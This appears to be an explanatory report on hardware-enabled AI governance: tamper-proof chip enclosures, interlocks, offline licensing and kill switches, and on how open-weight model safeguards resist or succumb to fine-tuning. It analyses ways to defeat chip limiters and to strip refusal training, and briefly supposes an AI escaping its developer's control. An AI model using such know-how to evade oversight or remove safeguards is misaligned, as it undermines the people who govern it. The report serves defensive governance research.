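A guarantee processor that sits beside the accelerator relies on readings that someone might falsify. In a variant called the interlock, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the processor. The processor can therefore stop a forbidden job by withholding data, without relying on the accelerator's internal workings. It can also detect which chips are working together, which a counter on a single chip cannot do.

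An interlock could go on the chip, beside it, in its memory or in the network card that connects it to the rest of the data centre. The report favours the network card because other companies could modify it without redesigning the chip. But an interlock there would miss data that neighbouring GPUs exchange over their own links.

### Checking and updating a rule

Suppose that a rule limits the training of any model to 10²⁵ operations. The interlocks could enforce it like this:

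1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory, and its interlock sets a counter to zero.
2. The interlock counts the accelerator's operations as it works.
3. Before sending data to another chip, the interlock attaches a list of every chip that contributed to the data, with each chip's count.
4. The receiving interlock merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.
5. If the total exceeds 10²⁵, the interlock stops the job.

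Listing each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

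Someone could still try to pass off a partly trained model as ordinary data to hide the computation already spent on it. The designers suggest that auditors check where outside data came from, or that the interlock delay any unexplained data. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ through a chain of runs would take more than two years.

Rules about purpose are much harder to enforce. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a user searching a computer system for flaws. The chip cannot detect whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

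A guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the authorised parties, such as five out of seven, have signed them. Owners who use a flexHEG to prove compliance have a reason to install new rules, because each report lists the rules it covers, but owners under an enforced limit may prefer to keep the old ones. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that the processor block the accelerator unless the owner installs an update regularly, perhaps every three months.

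David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), who came up with the original concept, wants much more frequent updates. In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, he suggests sending them as often as every ten minutes so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. The updates could arrive over a link that lets data in but not out. With a three-month interval, an owner could keep working under an outdated rule for up to three months. But if chips stopped whenever they missed a ten-minute update, the delivery system would have to be extremely reliable.

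### Inside the enclosure

Manufacturers have protected cryptographic processors with secure enclosures for decades. In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such equipment, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM model.

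The enclosure's wall contains a conductive mesh, a thin track that winds back and forth across the whole surface. A circuit monitors the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone breaks through. Such meshes have usually required special materials and manufacturing. Götte and Scheuermann (2026), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, built a monitoring circuit that works with ordinary circuit boards and uses less than €10 worth of components. It sends pulses along the mesh and uses their reflections as a fingerprint. They tested it against several types of advanced attack, and it missed none. A flexHEG designer would need to know how often such a circuit raises a false alarm in a hot, vibrating server, since the alarm might destroy the chip.

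Other sensors can detect intrusions that leave the mesh intact by measuring temperature, light, radiation or voltage. A radio sensor can record how signals reflect inside the enclosure and detect when a foreign object changes the pattern, but tests of one prototype used only metal probes. The report recommends using several sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot succeed by defeating only one.

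The clock also needs protection, because an owner who slowed it down could keep using an expired rule or licence. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo setting out the original idea, puts a real-time clock within the area the tamper sensors cover.

The sensors also need power while the chip is in a warehouse or on a lorry. A battery is the obvious solution, but the memo also suggests supplying power throughout shipping, as with refrigerated goods, or building in a fail-safe that destroys the chip if its power runs out. The fail-safe would prevent a flat battery from leaving a working chip unprotected, but it would also destroy chips left in storage for too long.

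O'Gara and colleagues recommend exploring physically unclonable functions (PUFs) as a way to avoid batteries. A PUF derives a secret key from tiny random variations in a material, in this case the enclosure's wall. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer recover its key. But deriving the key may take seconds, compared with milliseconds for active sensors to respond, and that is too slow to stop some attacks.

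When the sensors detect tampering, the simplest response is to erase the chip's keys. This keeps encrypted data secret and prevents the chip from signing attestation reports, so it can no longer pass as compliant. Erasing keys can protect a model's weights, but it does not enforce a speed limit, because the accelerator can still calculate. A designer could encrypt some firmware that the accelerator needs, so that losing the key would disable the chip. But then one leaked copy of the decrypted firmware could unlock every chip of the same design.

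A limiter therefore needs a response that ruins the accelerator itself. A designer could build in thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that start open and close permanently under a high voltage. The chip would work only with the antifuses in the right pattern, and tampering would scramble that pattern. Antifuses have to be part of the original chip design, so for existing chips the designers suggest capacitors that would send a damaging voltage through critical circuits. In the BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a speaker reported physically destroying data-centre GPUs in tests, but had not yet solved the problems of permits, safe handling and shipping.

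A hacker who could trigger a self-destruct mechanism over a network could wipe out a whole data centre. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the tamper circuit completely separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to trigger it remotely.

### What sealing a chip costs

The designers roughly guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would be a significant burden in typical use, or 5% where regulations require the system. Cooling alone could be a problem, since a Blackwell GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure's wall goes between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it goes around the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through it. For this, the designers suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through without a direct line of sight, or a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. The chip's fast data links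 also have to cross the wall.

Repairs are another difficulty, because technicians should not be able to open the sealed enclosure. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops.

Suppose each GPU has a 5% chance of failing in a year. The chance of at least one failure is 34% in an enclosure with eight GPUs and about 98% in one with 72. Designers could include spare GPUs. This is easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of chips, where one failure disrupts the routing of data.

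Small enclosures limit the loss when a GPU fails, but engineers have to tailor them to each type of accelerator. Larger ones are quicker to design, and an enclosure can be as large as the whole data centre. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks and for entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another. These measures protect model weights from intruders but do little to stop an owner from removing a capability limit, because the owner controls the building.

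False alarms could be expensive. If one chip in 1,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, an owner with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million. Over five years, the losses would reach about 0.5% of the fleet. A designer could have the first alarm erase only the keys, which the maker might restore after an inspection. The chip would destroy itself only if several sensors detected tampering. This would save chips but make it easier for an attacker to succeed by defeating a few of the sensors.

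An interlock might also slow the accelerator. An H100 can exchange about 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network, 900 with neighbouring GPUs and 3,000 with its own memory. The designers estimate that encrypting the network traffic would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for traffic between GPUs and 11% for memory traffic. The lower overhead is a reason to place the interlock well away from the memory, but the estimates cover only the computing work, not the delay.

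Encryption alone is probably manageable, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks already do it, but an interlock would have to check the data too. Ansari considers it an open question how much passing everything through one processor would reduce performance, and adds that the processor would be a single point of failure.

### Whether the enclosure has to withstand a state

The 2024 memo said that nobody, however sophisticated, should have a technically viable way to bypass the checks without leaving the device permanently unusable. It justified this standard by arguing that states would keep racing to build more powerful AI if they thought a rival could break the rules, and that punishment after a catastrophe would come too late. The memo also predicted that flexHEGs would make chip registries and human inspections unnecessary.

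In 2025, Petrie and colleagues still aimed for hardware that could withstand tampering by states, but accepted that early versions would probably need occasional inspections. Inspectors would need a register of who owns each chip and where it is, so owners would lose some of the privacy that the memo had promised. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Its development plan starts with a tamper-evident enclosure.

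Ansari would settle for tamper evidence even in the long run, with inspectors looking for traces of an attack. Shavit writes that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), checking for tampering should be easy if the chips are tamper-evident to begin with. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that there are limits to how thorough inspections can be, and that preventing tampering reduces the need to trust everyone who can touch the hardware.

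The disagreement is largely about what happens if a state stops cooperating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Ansari takes as a model, works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off a reactor. A state that expelled AI inspectors would keep its chips and could remove the limiters openly. Tamper-responding enclosures would slow it down, but nobody knows by how much. Ansari's standard is therefore easier to meet, but sufficient only if other states can respond before the unlocked chips cause serious harm.

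### What inspection adds

Inspectors can check a sample of chips rather than every one. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspections in which inspectors choose chips at random by their unique identifiers and the data centre's operator gives them access.

Suppose an owner has altered 1% of its chips. Each chip the inspectors pick at random has a 99% chance of being intact. If they check 300, the chance that all are intact is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. This chance hardly depends on the size of the fleet. Checking 300 chips out of a million gives the same 95% chance of catching an owner who has altered 10,000.

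| Share of chips altered | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Inspecting a random sample of chips works best for limits that an owner can defeat only by altering many chips, such as a limit on large training runs. If ten unlocked chips in a fleet of a million are enough to run a dangerous model, a random inspection of 300 chips would miss all ten 99.7% of the time. Preventing harms that require so few chips takes tamper-responding enclosures, or the developer has to keep the owner from obtaining the model.

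The 95% figure assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding one falls to 78%, and they have to check 600 chips to get back to 95%. If one intact chip in 1,000 looks altered, inspectors who check 300 of an honest owner's chips have a 26% chance of making a false accusation. They therefore need a second, more careful test before they accuse anyone.

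An owner might also claim that the altered chips are lost or broken. Inspectors should count missing chips as possible violations and check that each chip's serial number matches the one they asked for.

Repeated visits help if the altered chips stay in the fleet. Inspectors who check 100 chips every three months have a 63% chance of finding an altered chip on the first visit and a 95% chance by the third. Baker recommends video surveillance and randomly timed visits at short notice, so that owners have no time to hide evidence. The IAEA already combines such methods. It has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities and increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

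Owners may worry that inspectors will learn their secrets, so Shavit suggests inspecting the chips at a neutral site after the owner has removed any storage devices. The number of inspections is partly a political choice. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that during the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty that government was willing to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

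Random checks for damage would also miss a backdoor added in the factory, because every chip in a compromised production run would have the same flaw and no signs of tampering. Ansari considers such backdoors a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking some chips apart and comparing them with the design documents. If the whole run has the flaw, one chip is enough to reveal it, provided the inspectors can recognise it.

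## Requiring a licence inside the chip

An ordinary AI chip runs until somebody stops it, and inspectors have no way to switch it off if its owner stops cooperating. A licensed chip stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run, so an owner who disconnects it from the network only prevents it from getting its next licence. Unlike a licensed chip, a chip with Ma and Forzani's throttle keeps running by default.

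Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle a train driver must keep holding down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that AI chips need one because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that a licence can travel on physical media, so the scheme also works in data centres with no outside connection. This is why it is called "offline licensing". O'Gara and colleagues compare the licences to temporary passwords, each of which unlocks a set amount of work. They suggest licensing for chips exported to countries where theft or smuggling is likely.

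### Licensing through firmware

CNAS and RAND both described offline licensing in January 2024, and in April Petrie worked out a version that chip makers could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, with the regulator's signature. After secure boot, the firmware looks in the chip's memory for a licence and checks four things:

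- The identity number matches this chip.
- The licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used.
- The allowance is plausible (not negative, for instance).
- The signature matches the regulator's public key.

If all four are right, the firmware records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and lets the chip work. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence.

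The record of used licences is a weak point because an owner who could erase it could reuse one licence forever. Petrie suggests keeping the record in fuses, like the firmware ratchet, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A chip with 100 spare fuses could use 100 licences, which would last a little over two years at about eight days each. For 100 licences to last five years, each would have to cover about 18 days, and the regulator could then wait up to 18 days instead of eight for a chip to stop.

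Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes requiring an attestation report showing that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones. He also describes an alternative that avoids both problems, in which the chip generates a random number each time it starts and the regulator signs a permission for that number alone.

The main advantage of the firmware version is that it could be built quickly. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and something more robust six, and that deployment on new and existing chips would be possible within a year. The main weakness is that the chip has only one copy of each protection, so a usable flaw in any of them is enough to defeat the licensing. If the signature check, ratchet, licence record, meter and halting mechanism each have a 1% chance of containing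 such a flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 5%.

Al Ramiah and colleagues rate firmware licensing as easy to introduce but not very resistant to tampering. Petrie concedes that it is open to physical attack, though he thinks such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He presents it as a first step towards a hardware version that could use the same licences and approval process.

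### Following one licence

Petrie published that hardware version in September 2025. It replaces the single check with thousands of security blocks, each of which has its own lock and does a small part of the chip's ordinary work. For example, a block might act as a switch that sends data left if the data's address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the block stops, the data does not get through and the chip's calculations go wrong.

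A licence for one block works like this:

1. The chip powers on. The block's usage allowance, the number of operations it may still perform, is zero.
2. The block generates a random number of 128 binary digits, known as a nonce.
3. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authoriser.
4. The authoriser signs the nonce with its private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
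5. The block checks the signature, using a public key wired permanently into its circuits, and checks that the licence is for its current nonce. If both are right, it raises its allowance by a set amount.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one.
7. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip's work until it receives another licence.

The third step does not require trusting the controller or the owner, because if either changed a nonce in transit, the resulting licence would not work.

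Petrie assumes two licences per block per day. At an A100's clock speed, a block that performed one operation per cycle would need an allowance of about 6 × 10¹³ operations to last 12 hours. Because the allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, the block does not need a reliable clock. But a chip working at a tenth of that rate could keep running for five days after the authoriser stopped signing licences.

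A longer licence lets a cut-off chip run for longer, but it also gives an honest owner more time to fix a broken connection. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, with satellite links or couriers for emergencies. Every allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so a stolen chip stops working once it is unplugged, and a data centre needs new licences for every block before it can resume after a power cut.

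Short licences also give the authoriser a lot of work. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day, would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Weekly licences would cut this to about 17,000 a second, but a chip could then run at full load for up to a week after the authoriser stopped renewing its licences.

The traffic may also worry owners who want no data to leave their buildings. Petrie estimates the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip, which is roughly right for a chip with 1,000 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. If 10,000 such chips each made two requests a day, they would send out 3.2 gigabytes daily. Even if someone used the whole channel to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, it would take about ten months.

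A different layout could let the blocks slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. If they controlled four-fifths of its cores, the chip would run at about a fifth of its full speed. Petrie also suggests that future licences could permit only particular models or workloads.

### How much of the chip the blocks need

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie allows about 9,000 logic gates for it, at four transistors each, and rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

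The 9,000-gate figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a processor of 8,958 gates designed for low-power devices. The processor needs 285,000 clock cycles for the main step of the calculation, and a signature check takes about two such steps. Even at a hundredth of an A100's clock speed, a check would take about 40 milliseconds, a negligible fraction of a 12-hour licence.

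However, Wenger and Hutter's processor uses a 163-bit curve. Breaking such a curve takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, and American standards now set the minimum at 2¹¹². A stronger curve needs a larger circuit. So do defences against physical attack, which is why Ansari considers 40,000 transistors tight. But Petrie's design has room for larger blocks. If they were three times the size, 10,000 of them would still take up only 1.5% of the chip. The harder part is probably fitting thousands of them into a layout where every signal has to arrive on time, a complication that Petrie acknowledges.

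### Whether a nonce could repeat

If a block repeated a nonce, its old licence would work again. Petrie estimates this risk in a footnote, for a million chips over five years:

1,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences a day × 1,825 days = 3.65 × 10¹² licences

The footnote gives 36 × 10¹², which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error does not affect the conclusion, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 10⁻²⁶ with the corrected figure and 10⁻²⁵ with the original. Even with the larger figure, the chance that any two nonces match during the five years is about 2 in a trillion.

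These figures hold only if the nonces are random. Petrie warns that random number generators are difficult to verify and recommends combining several sources of randomness in each block.

### Testing the case for redundancy

In computer security, a defender usually has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Petrie argues that embedded blocks reverse this, because an attacker has to defeat every block without damaging the chip.

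Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks and an attacker's method defeats each with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance of defeating them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If every attempt used up a chip, the attacker would go through about 23,000 chips for each success, which would cost nearly $700 million at $30,000 per chip.

This protection is sensitive to the attacker's success rate. A method that worked on 99.93% of blocks would unlock about half the chips. It also depends on whether the attacker really has to defeat every block. Petrie says so in his introduction but later writes that an attacker would need to disable "the majority" of them. The difference is enormous, because a chip that still works with a few blocks stopped is much easier to unlock:

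| Stopped blocks the chip can tolerate, out of 1,000 | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 20 | Over 99% |

If defeating a bare majority of the blocks were enough, this attacker would almost always succeed. GPU makers already sell chips with some faulty cores switched off, so a chip could realistically work with some of its parts disabled. The designer therefore has to put the blocks where the chip cannot work around them. Petrie recommends auditing the finished layout to confirm that several blocks control every path data can take.

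The blocks are also unlikely to fail independently, since they are copies of one circuit. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw that defeats all of them, the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 0.004% to just over 1%. Using 10,000 blocks instead of 1,000 would hardly reduce that chance.

### Mixing the designs

Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip to guard against shared flaws. Some would use the same circuit in a different physical layout, and others would use a different signature algorithm, ideally one that resists quantum computers. An algorithm built into the circuit can't be updated, just like a boot ROM, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced are a reason not to rely on a single algorithm.

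He also sketches three designs that each do without something the main design relies on:

- **No random numbers.** The block combines its own identity number with a counter, so that no nonce repeats. It burns one antifuse for each licence, and 2,000 antifuses are enough for daily licences over five years. But burning them takes a high voltage from outside the block, and someone might disable that supply.
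- **No public-key cryptography.** The block and the authoriser share a secret 256-bit key. Quantum computers are less of a threat to this kind of cryptography, but the chip now contains secrets worth stealing. Each block therefore needs its own key, so that one stolen key does not unlock the rest.
- **No cryptography at all.** The block and the authoriser share a list of 10,000 random bits. Each nonce picks out 50 positions in the list, and the licence consists of the bits at those positions.

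Petrie works out how long the last design would stay secure. With monthly licences and occasional restarts, a block would use about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. Someone who had kept every licence would know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next one and have to guess the other 25. That could take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year if the block allows one per second.

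If 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips used this design, the authoriser would have to keep 1.25 terabytes of secret bits, and anyone who stole them could license those blocks. Petrie's area estimate for the shared-key design appears to contain a unit error. He gives the encryption circuit 20 square micrometres on an older manufacturing process, which is room for a few dozen gates at most.

In this example, the chip has 1,000 blocks of each design and the attacker has to defeat all of them:

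| Blocks on the chip | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| One design, no shared flaw | 0.004% |
| One design, 1% chance of a shared flaw | 1% |
| Two designs, each with a separate 1% chance | 0.01% |
| The same two designs, plus a 0.1% chance of a flaw common to both | 0.11% |

Adding a second design makes the chip about 100 times as secure, but even a small chance of a flaw shared by both designs cancels most of the gain. Blocks of different designs might still share a factory, a power supply or an authoriser whose keys someone could steal. Mixing designs also works only if the chip needs the blocks of every design to run. If it could run with half its blocks stopped, a flaw in one design might be enough to get around the licence requirement.

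### Whom the design is meant to stop

Petrie's goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so the design can succeed even if someone unlocks a few. The main adversary is a secret project with about $1 billion and strong hardware expertise but no state backing. That budget works out to $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips.

The earlier formula for when removal pays sets no upper limit here, because an unlicensed chip does no work (*f* is 0) and no number of them can replace one that runs. The project would instead compare the cost of unlocking a chip with the price of a chip that never had the blocks. While older chips remain on sale, that price may be well under $100,000.

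The harder case, which Petrie calls the ambitious threat model, is a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. Longview Philanthropy, in *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, is pessimistic about stopping such a state and considers covert adversaries, who fear detection, a more promising target. Petrie does not estimate how long a state would need. Until someone tests real chips, it is safer to assume that the blocks would delay a state, not stop it.

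The design also has to protect owners. Petrie wants to ensure that nobody can use the blocks to halt legitimate work, leak data or alter calculations. Losing every copy of the authoriser's private key would disable all the chips permanently, so he recommends encrypted backups in several locations.

This list of adversaries omits the AI itself. Ma and Forzani criticise licensing schemes for focusing on people who should not have the chip. A data centre with valid licences could be running an AI that has escaped its developer's control. The blocks would keep working until their licensed allowances ran out, unless the operator cut the power first.

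### Prototypes and criticism

Petrie's embedded off-switch still exists only as a design. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Petrie's profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists building off-switches for accelerators among his current projects at the Future of Life Institute.

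The closest thing to a prototype is in a student thesis from the same month, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote the circuit code for a kill switch and verified it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit correctly authenticated commands and rejected repeated ones. It would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area, which makes Petrie's estimate of half a millionth per block more believable, although Forzani's circuit uses a shared secret key rather than public-key signatures. Checking a command took about 1,376 cycles, or one microsecond at an A100's clock speed.

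But Forzani's switch acts only when a trusted monitor sends a command, so blocking the command leaves the chip running. It is also a single module, and nobody has yet shown that thousands of blocks can work together on a real accelerator without slowing it down or stopping it by mistake.

Ansari's main criticism is that the blocks are exposed across the whole surface of the chip, with no single boundary to defend. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, as in flexHEG, is easier to protect physically, but it is a single point of failure. Ansari prefers the enclosure for international agreements. For cooperative companies in the near term, he would adapt the performance counters already in GPUs. The blocks and an enclosure can also be used together. Petrie lists enclosures among his own countermeasures, and an attacker who got through one would still face the blocks.

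Chip makers would have to cooperate, and the largest, NVIDIA, has already ruled out kill switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects that GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. A regulator could exempt such equipment, since the chips that train frontier models are mostly in data centres. The objection is harder to answer for a hospital that runs its models on licensed data-centre chips, because a fault at the authoriser could stop work that nobody had reason to restrict.

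Interest in licensing has continued all the same. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes using signed licences to govern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Each licence would give an agent's hardware a budget and an expiry date, and a separate limit in the chip would cap the budget any licence could grant. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the CNAS operating licence as a proposal.

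Even if chip makers agreed, embedded blocks would arrive slowly. According to Ansari, CNAS expected on-chip mechanisms to take another four years after development to become widespread enough. Nobody can add blocks to a finished chip, so firmware is the only licensing option for accelerators already in data centres.

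## Keeping limits in the model from being trained away

A throttle, meter or licence limits only the chip that contains it, so even a perfect limiter in every new data-centre chip would not restrict models running on other machines. A model is a file, and its owner can copy it to any machine with enough memory. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them.

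A developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines that pass attestation, but then the model is no longer open-weight. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer loses most of its other controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that users can easily disable any filter that comes with an open-weight model, and that nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

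The remaining option is to build limits into the weights themselves, but the owner can change every weight. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this expensive. Because one unlocked copy can serve everyone, the cost has to deter the most capable owner, not just the average one.

### Five ways to limit the weights

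| Method | What the developer does | Locked or omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline certain requests | Locked |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to do badly on a subject | Mostly locked |
| Tamper-resistant training | Simulates attempts to restore an ability and trains the model to withstand them | Locked, with a stronger lock |
| Data filtering | Removes a subject from the data before training | Omitted |
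| Knowledge localisation | Confines a subject to certain weights and deletes them before release | Omitted from the released copy, if the confinement worked |

Omission gives weaker protection in a model than on a chip, because an owner cannot add missing circuits to a finished chip but can train a model on almost any subject. A model that never saw any virology lacks that knowledge, but its general training makes the subject quicker to learn. The amount of later training needed to restore an ability is therefore a useful measure for all five methods.

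### Refusal training and unlearning

In refusal training, the developer shows the model prohibited requests paired with refusals and adjusts its weights until it declines similar requests. However, the knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights.

People have often removed refusal training with few resources. *TamperBench* subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of modification. At least one kind raised each model's score above 0.74 on a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1, even counting only modifications that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. A developer of an open-weight model can use refusal training to discourage casual misuse, but should not rely on it to stop anyone willing to retrain the model.

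Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. The developer trains a finished model further so that it gets worse at one subject and stays the same at others. A widely tested method called RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of that subject while keeping its representation of other material steady.

The knowledge usually survives unlearning as well. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in the most comprehensive tests, unlearning was about as easy to reverse as refusal training, because both mainly hide knowledge. Research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leave them intact.

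Unlearning can also damage harmless knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that standard tests check subjects far from the one the developer removed. A model could lose much of its knowledge of ordinary biology along with the dangerous part and still score well overall, so a developer should test closely related subjects separately.

### Training a model to resist modification

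Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's capability limits harder to train away. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to restore a restricted ability, then adjusts the weights so that those attempts achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a well-known version, TAR, in 2024.

Later tests of TAR were disappointing. *Deep Ignorance* cites two studies in which TAR held up poorly under further training, made the model's writing less fluent and harmed unrelated abilities. In *TamperBench*, 21 models lost their refusals, including a version of Llama 3 8B that Tamirisa and colleagues had trained with TAR and versions with four other defences.

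*TamperBench* also notes that papers introducing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but in tests by other researchers the best defences lasted several hundred. Developers can only simulate attacks they think of, and a real attacker can try others. Anyone judging a model with this kind of protection should give little weight to the developer's own figure.

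### Leaving the knowledge out

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some of the models saw all the data, and others saw data without certain biology topics. The topics were harmless ones that stand in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filter worked in two stages:

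1. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list. About 8% of documents in the main training phase were flagged.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and removed those that really concerned the restricted topics.

A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed everything flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training did.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the restricted topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Their resistance was over ten times better than that of the unlearning methods in the comparison.

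Filtering also helps owners who want to keep the limit in place. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered ones still lacked knowledge of the restricted topics, but circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working. A hospital could therefore adapt a filtered model to its own records with less risk of accidentally weakening the limit.

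The 300 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for under $100 of computing time. *Deep Ignorance* accepts that more training steps would cost little, but argues that getting good data may be the real obstacle, since the collection of biology texts and questions used in the tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

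Casper and colleagues report that another team found data filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed or the filter was poor. Without those details, a buyer learns very little from a developer's statement that it filtered a model's data.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Filtering out whole documents can leave fragments in other documents that a model can learn from. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Removing every document that contains a fragment would also remove a lot of harmless text.

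Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and used medicine as the restricted subject, because models that small have no dangerous abilities to measure. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were filtered out, the fraction was about 1/30.

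The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects did not change. Its written answers were often nonsense. For example, one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

A model that is ignorant but still answers confidently could be dangerous, so Rathi and Radford also tried to teach their models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model learned to refuse them twice as reliably as an unfiltered one. The document-filtered model learned badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine data filtering with refusal training if the filter is precise.

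In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed text in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

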